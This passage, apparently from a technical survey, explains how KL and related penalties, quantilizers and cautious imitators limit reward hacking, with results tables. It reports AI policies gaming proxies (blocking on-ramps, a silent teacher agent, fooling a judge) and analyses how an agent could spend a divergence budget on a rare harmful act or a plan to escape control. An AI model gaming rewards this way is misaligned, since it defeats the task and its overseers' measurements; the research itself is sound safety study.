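where χ² is the divergence between the occupancy measures. If the bracket is positive, the true reward must have improved. The weaker the correlation, the larger the penalty has to be, a point that *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats in building on this work. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can provide a guarantee of this kind.

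The guaranteed improvement is modest, at most 0.5√χ² standard deviations for r = 0.8 and 0.15√χ² for r = 0.3. In some problems the bracket can't be made positive, even though a better policy exists. The best penalty weight also depends on r, which a developer can't calculate without knowing the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and an insulin pump, and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The table shows the median true reward over five runs (in thousands for traffic and insulin), and higher is better:

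| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the results were very poor. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was average speed, and the policy learned to block the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could move freely. Every penalty prevented these failures. Applying the penalty to occupancy instead of actions brought most of the further improvement, especially for insulin. Switching from KL to χ² made a large difference only in the grid world. Each figure uses the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, which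 a developer couldn't measure, so the results in practice would probably be worse.

An occupancy penalty is also harder to compute. The divergence can't be calculated directly from the policy's probabilities, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it from the output of an extra network, called a discriminator, which they train to tell apart the situations the two policies reach. The discriminator has to keep learning as the policy changes.

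When a chatbot gives a single response, the whole response counts as one action, so occupancy and action penalties are the same. They differ for multi-turn conversations and for agents that use tools. Kwa and colleagues point out that a KL penalty on occupancy is still vulnerable to heavy-tailed errors in the reward.

### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues try to steer the policy towards responses that the reward model scores accurately, rather than keep it near the reference model. If similar responses have similar true rewards, then a proxy reward that jumps between similar responses must be wrong about at least one of them. Their method, gradient regularisation, therefore penalises the squared length of the gradient of the expected reward. This moves training towards the flat regions that reference resets also reach.

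To compute this penalty, a program calculates the gradient, moves the weights a small distance along it and recalculates. The difference between the two gradients shows how to make the gradient shorter. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on mathematics problems, the penalty raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step took about 1% longer.

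The table compares the method with a KL penalty, using win rates for AlpacaFarm and accuracy for GSM8K:

| Task and Qwen2.5 model | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, program, 0.5B | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, program, 1.5B | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, language-model judge, 0.5B | 24.2% | 41.0% |
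| GSM8K, language-model judge, 1.5B | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularisation did better in every row. The AlpacaFarm comparison is fairer because Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of both methods for each model. Its margins are mostly smaller. They also repeated the whole process twice for the 1.5B model, with new reward models. Gradient regularisation clearly beat KL when the reward model was weak, but reference resets did slightly better with the most accurate reward model.

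In the run where an unpenalised model learned to fool the judge, the gradient grew as the cheating began. A developer could watch for this growth without knowing the true reward, but couldn't detect the cheating from the divergence or the proxy reward alone.

The assumption about similar responses is doubtful for mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour a region where the reward is flat but wrong, and where the size of the gradient would be misleading, though they didn't see this happen. But a reward model that overrates length, as Gao and colleagues describe, may do so smoothly across a wide range of answers, and a penalty on sharp changes would probably do little to prevent that.

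## Rare harmful acts and flaws in the reference model

A policy can earn a good average reward and still occasionally do something disastrous. Limiting its divergence from the default policy may discourage acts that the default policy almost never takes, but how much this protects against disasters depends on the kind of limit and on whether the default policy is itself safe.

### How likely one act can become

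Suppose the default policy takes some harmful act with probability p0 and the new policy takes it with probability p. Sort all outcomes into those that include the act and those that don't. By the chain rule, the total divergence is the divergence between these two-outcome distributions plus the expected divergence within each group. Divergence within a group is never negative, so

p ln(p/p0) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − p0) ) ≤ KL(π||π0)

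A policy reaches this limit if it raises the probability of every outcome that includes the act by the same factor and lowers the probability of every other outcome by a second factor. The table gives the highest possible p for an act that the default takes one time in a million. It also shows a stricter kind of limit, a ratio cap, where no outcome can be more than a fixed number of times as likely as it is under the default.

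| b | Highest p with a KL budget of b nats | Highest p with a ratio cap of e^b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.0000011 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.0000027 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.022 |

A ratio cap of e¹⁰ also keeps the KL divergence at or below 10 nats, because the divergence is an average of log-ratios. A KL budget of 10 nats doesn't guarantee the same ratio cap, because it limits only the average, and a policy can use most of the budget on one act.

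Making the act rarer under the default helps little with a KL budget. For small p0, the left side of the inequality is roughly p ln(1/p0), which grows only with the logarithm of the act's rarity. If the default takes the act once in a billion times, a budget of 10 nats still allows a probability of 0.52, while the ratio cap allows 0.000022.

Developers usually measure divergence as an average over prompts, which weakens the limit further. A policy with an average divergence of 0.1 nats could match the reference model on 99% of prompts and diverge by 10 nats on the other 1%.

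### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent with a built-in ratio cap, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up 10% of the default policy's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their default probabilities. No action becomes more than ten times as likely, so an act that the default takes once in a million times happens at most once in 100,000. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the default is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. A KL budget of that size, without the ratio cap, would allow the same act 20% of the time.

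The cap also limits harms that nobody has specified. For any measure of harm that is never negative, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times the default's. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that quantilizers give the best guaranteed performance if the part of the true reward missing from the proxy has a known upper limit. Without that limit, only pure imitation of the default has a guarantee. The missing part could then average zero under the default because large benefits cancel large harms, and a quantilizer might select the harmful actions.

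Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks by training networks to imitate the human demonstrations that scored highest on a proxy reward. Reinforcement-learning agents trained on the same proxy rewards exploited them. In a pinball game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept scoring. The quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents in every task, but only a 0.01-quantilizer controlling a hopping robot did much better than plain imitation. The quantilizers in the other two tasks did somewhat worse than imitation, even in pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

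The cap is much weaker if an agent applies it separately at every step. Suppose a harmful plan has six steps and the default takes each step with probability 0.1, so it completes the plan one time in a million. If each step ranks highest, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses one step at a time completes the plan every time. According to MIRI, Taylor had already found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

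*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises two more practical problems, which are how to find a default distribution worth trusting and how to choose the cap. Loosening the cap seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizer also has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. As a partial answer, MIRI's summary suggests that if the default policy rarely hands decisions to a maximising agent, a quantilizer will rarely do so either.

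### When a penalty acts as a cap

The exact optimum of a penalised problem obeys a ratio cap too. The tilted policy multiplies each default probability by exp(r/β)/Z, and Z is at least exp(lowest reward/β). No outcome can therefore become more than

exp( (highest reward − lowest reward)/β )

times as likely. With rewards between 0 and 1, a β of 0.1 gives a cap of e¹⁰, so the optimum takes a once-in-a-million act at most 2.2% of the time. At β = 0.05 the cap is about 485 million, which offers no protection against an act that common.

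A hard budget on divergence doesn't fix the cap in this way. Suppose the harmful act has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0. At β = 0.1, the tilted policy takes the act 2.2% of the time and diverges by only 0.19 nats, because diverging further would add more penalty than reward. With a budget of 10 nats and no penalty, the best policy takes the act 76% of the time. This is still a tilted policy, but the developer didn't choose its β, which is 0.067.

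Imperfect training can also break the cap. At β = 0.1, a policy whose reward minus penalty falls 0.05 short of the optimum diverges from the tilted policy by half a nat. That is enough for the trained policy to take an act 5% of the time when the tilted policy would take it one time in a million. A developer who saw only the shortfall might reasonably think training was nearly finished.

### The price of fewer bad outputs

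Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that the tilted policy uniquely maximizes the return (expected reward minus penalty), so pushing the total probability of bad outputs below its level under that policy must lower the return.

In theory, this loss in return can be very small. If we delete the bad outputs from the tilted policy and rescale the others, the new policy diverges from the tilted one by −ln(1 − b), where b is the probability we removed. For small b, the return falls by about βb, which is 0.0002 when b is 0.1% and β is 0.2. Larger losses in practice must come from training, which can't remove bad outputs so precisely.

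Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the policy produces it, which happens less often as training succeeds. Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, therefore trains a second model to write outputs that the policy might produce and that the reward model scores badly. RePULSe then lowers the policy's probability of producing them. In a small test, DistilGPT2 completed the words "This man is a" with up to two tokens. Standard training quickly made swear words rarer but then nearly stopped making progress, while RePULSe kept making them rarer with almost the same average reward.

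In tests with a KL penalty and models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, RePULSe also did better than the standard methods when bad outputs were already rare. RePULSe's second model roughly doubled the computation per update, so Zhao and colleagues gave it half as many updates. With weaker penalties, the policies were further from convergence and the standard methods did better with their extra updates. RePULSe also depends on the reward model to identify bad outputs, so it can't find a harmful act that the reward model scores highly.

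### Imitating people we trust

A safe default policy could still make a harmful act unlikely. But the usual reference model only imitates the people who wrote its training text, and it may sometimes do things they would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying close to an imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates.

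KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to an imitator that is close to the people it imitates, yet be far from those people. Suppose the people never take some act and the imitator takes it once in a thousand times. The people's divergence from the imitator is 0.001 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. But a policy allowed to diverge from the imitator by 1 nat can take the act 22% of the time, and its divergence from the people is infinite.

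Training an imitator makes such errors likely because it minimises the relative entropy of people's behaviour with respect to the imitator's, which hardly penalises the imitator for giving some probability to things people don't do.

### When something new happens

Cohen and colleagues also show that even an ideal imitator can have this problem. The imitator is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that predicts with every possible computer program at once. It gives each program an initial weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. In their model, trusted people choose the first actions in one long history, and then an agent takes over with a single KL budget for all its actions.

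Suppose something happens that has never happened before. For every program that predicts what the people do, there is a longer one that makes identical predictions until this event and then predicts a strategy that earns nearly the maximum reward. Both programs fit the past data equally well, so if the longer one needs n extra bits, its weight is 2⁻ⁿ times that of the shorter one. The imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking strategy at least that much weight, and an agent that adopts the strategy diverges from the imitator by at most n ln 2, or about 0.69n, nats.

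The agent incurs this divergence only once, however long it follows the strategy afterwards. The extra bits must describe the event, the reward function, a target for the reward and a procedure for finding a strategy that reaches it. They don't depend on how safely the people behaved. An agent can also imitate the people until a suitable event occurs, which uses none of its divergence budget, and then use all of it to switch to the strategy.

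More data makes the imitator better at predicting familiar situations, but it restricts the agent only by leaving fewer simple events that would be new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Their proof relies on the fact that a date such as "step 10¹⁰⁰" takes few symbols to describe, however far away it is. An agent that runs for a few years will never reach that step, so the result may exaggerate the problem for real systems. Still, Cohen and colleagues note that self-driving cars keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite their developers' enormous datasets.

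They don't conclude that developers should replace KL divergence with any other measure. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. Under a limit of 0.01 on this distance, an agent could take an act 1% of the time even if the default were the trusted people's actual policy and they never took that act. Any finite limit on KL divergence from their policy would rule the act out.

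### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model trained to predict text. In each 256-token episode, Mixtral wrote a student's side of a conversation, and an agent that adjusted Mixtral's token probabilities wrote the teacher's side. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on a sentiment classifier's rating of how positive the reply was. The team had trouble finding a fixed penalty per token that worked, because the agent either never learned a good strategy or found one and then ignored the penalty. They therefore built the agent so that its total divergence from Mixtral could not exceed a set limit of 10 or 20 nats per episode.

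The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short turns left room for more rewards. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it in the first few messages, after which Mixtral itself predicted that the silence would continue. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it kept the conversation silent only some of the time.

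GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teacher above the 10-nat agent's in 85% of transcript comparisons and above the 20-nat agent's in 89%. When the team doubled the episode length but kept the same budgets, empty messages were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The divergence per token had halved, so a low per-token divergence would have been a misleading sign of safety.

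Cohen and colleagues argue that the agents had moved further from real teachers than from Mixtral. A policy that always does something Mixtral does once in 22,000 conversations diverges from Mixtral by 10 nats, and they doubt that teachers in the training data fall silent even that often. This is plausible, but nobody measured it. Mixtral's training text may include badly formatted transcripts with many blank lines, in which case the model could be reproducing its data quite accurately. The 10-nat agents also weren't always silent, so for them the argument holds only if silence in the data is considerably rarer than once in 22,000 conversations.

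A commenter on the LessWrong thread *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggests penalising divergence at several scales, including in summaries of the text, where a lesson spent in silence would look odd. By the chain rule, a summary's divergence is never larger than the full text's, so a separate limit on summaries would matter only if it were stricter than the existing one. It would also still compare the agent with Mixtral, including any flaws Mixtral has. The commenter says the idea needs testing.

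### From silence to dangerous plans

A plan to escape human control would be much harder to predict than silence that has already begun. In the theorem, the ideal imitator can predict the whole reward-seeking strategy, so following it adds no further divergence after the switch. A real network that can't anticipate the next step of a clever plan gives that step a low probability, so the agent's divergence keeps growing. Cohen and colleagues point to Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. Even if that is right, today's networks may be too weak to imitate an excellent planner, though this limitation offers less protection as reference models improve.

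Task length also affects whether a policy can rely on the theorem's strategy. The theorem doesn't give the number of extra bits a strategy needs, but if it were 500, the switch would require at most 347 nats. A chatbot with a budget of 10 nats per conversation couldn't rely on the strategy, and it couldn't carry unused budget forward, because each new conversation starts without the context of the last. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens at an average of 0.01 nats each has a total budget of 1,000 nats. If developers use a fixed β instead of a budget, the penalty for the switch stays the same while the reward from it may grow with the length of the task.

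Reward-seeking is also simple to describe only if the agent can observe its reward, since the instruction can then be "make this number as large as possible". A chatbot trained from human feedback doesn't normally see its scores, so a program that maximised them might have to include a description of the reward model, which may have billions of parameters. An agent that can see its test results is closer to the situation in the theorem.

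Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes models more likely to exploit such measures. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open models and found that reasoning training raised the rate of specification gaming, meaning undesired behaviour that scores well, by 32% to 170%. These figures don't measure how much divergence the behaviour requires, so they support only part of the argument.

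Some reference models don't closely imitate people. After a reset, for example, the reference is a model that reinforcement learning has already changed, so limiting divergence from it also preserves any harmful behavior it has learned.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different default policy. A Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of many models of a person. Theirs keeps only the models that remain plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. The leftover probability goes to asking the person for help. Here is an example with two equally plausible models:

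| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| C | 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.10 |

The averaging imitator takes action C 2.5% of the time, and reinforcement learning could make C much more frequent. The cautious imitator never takes C, so no policy with a finite divergence from it can take C either. If the plausible models include the correct one, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A policy then diverges from the cautious imitator at least as much as from the person, so a limit on the first divergence also limits the second.

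Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) developed this imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, assuming only that the person's policy belongs to a known, countable class. They proved that the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over all time, so those probabilities approach zero. Under this result, they could still fall almost as slowly as one over the cube root of the number of steps, which is about 1% after a million steps.

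Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model. Developers could train several networks and use the lowest of their probabilities, but networks trained on similar data may all make the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. The method also needs people who can answer when the system asks for help, and staying close to human behaviour may prevent the system from using some superhuman abilities. Even a perfect version would rule out only acts that the people it imitates would never attempt.
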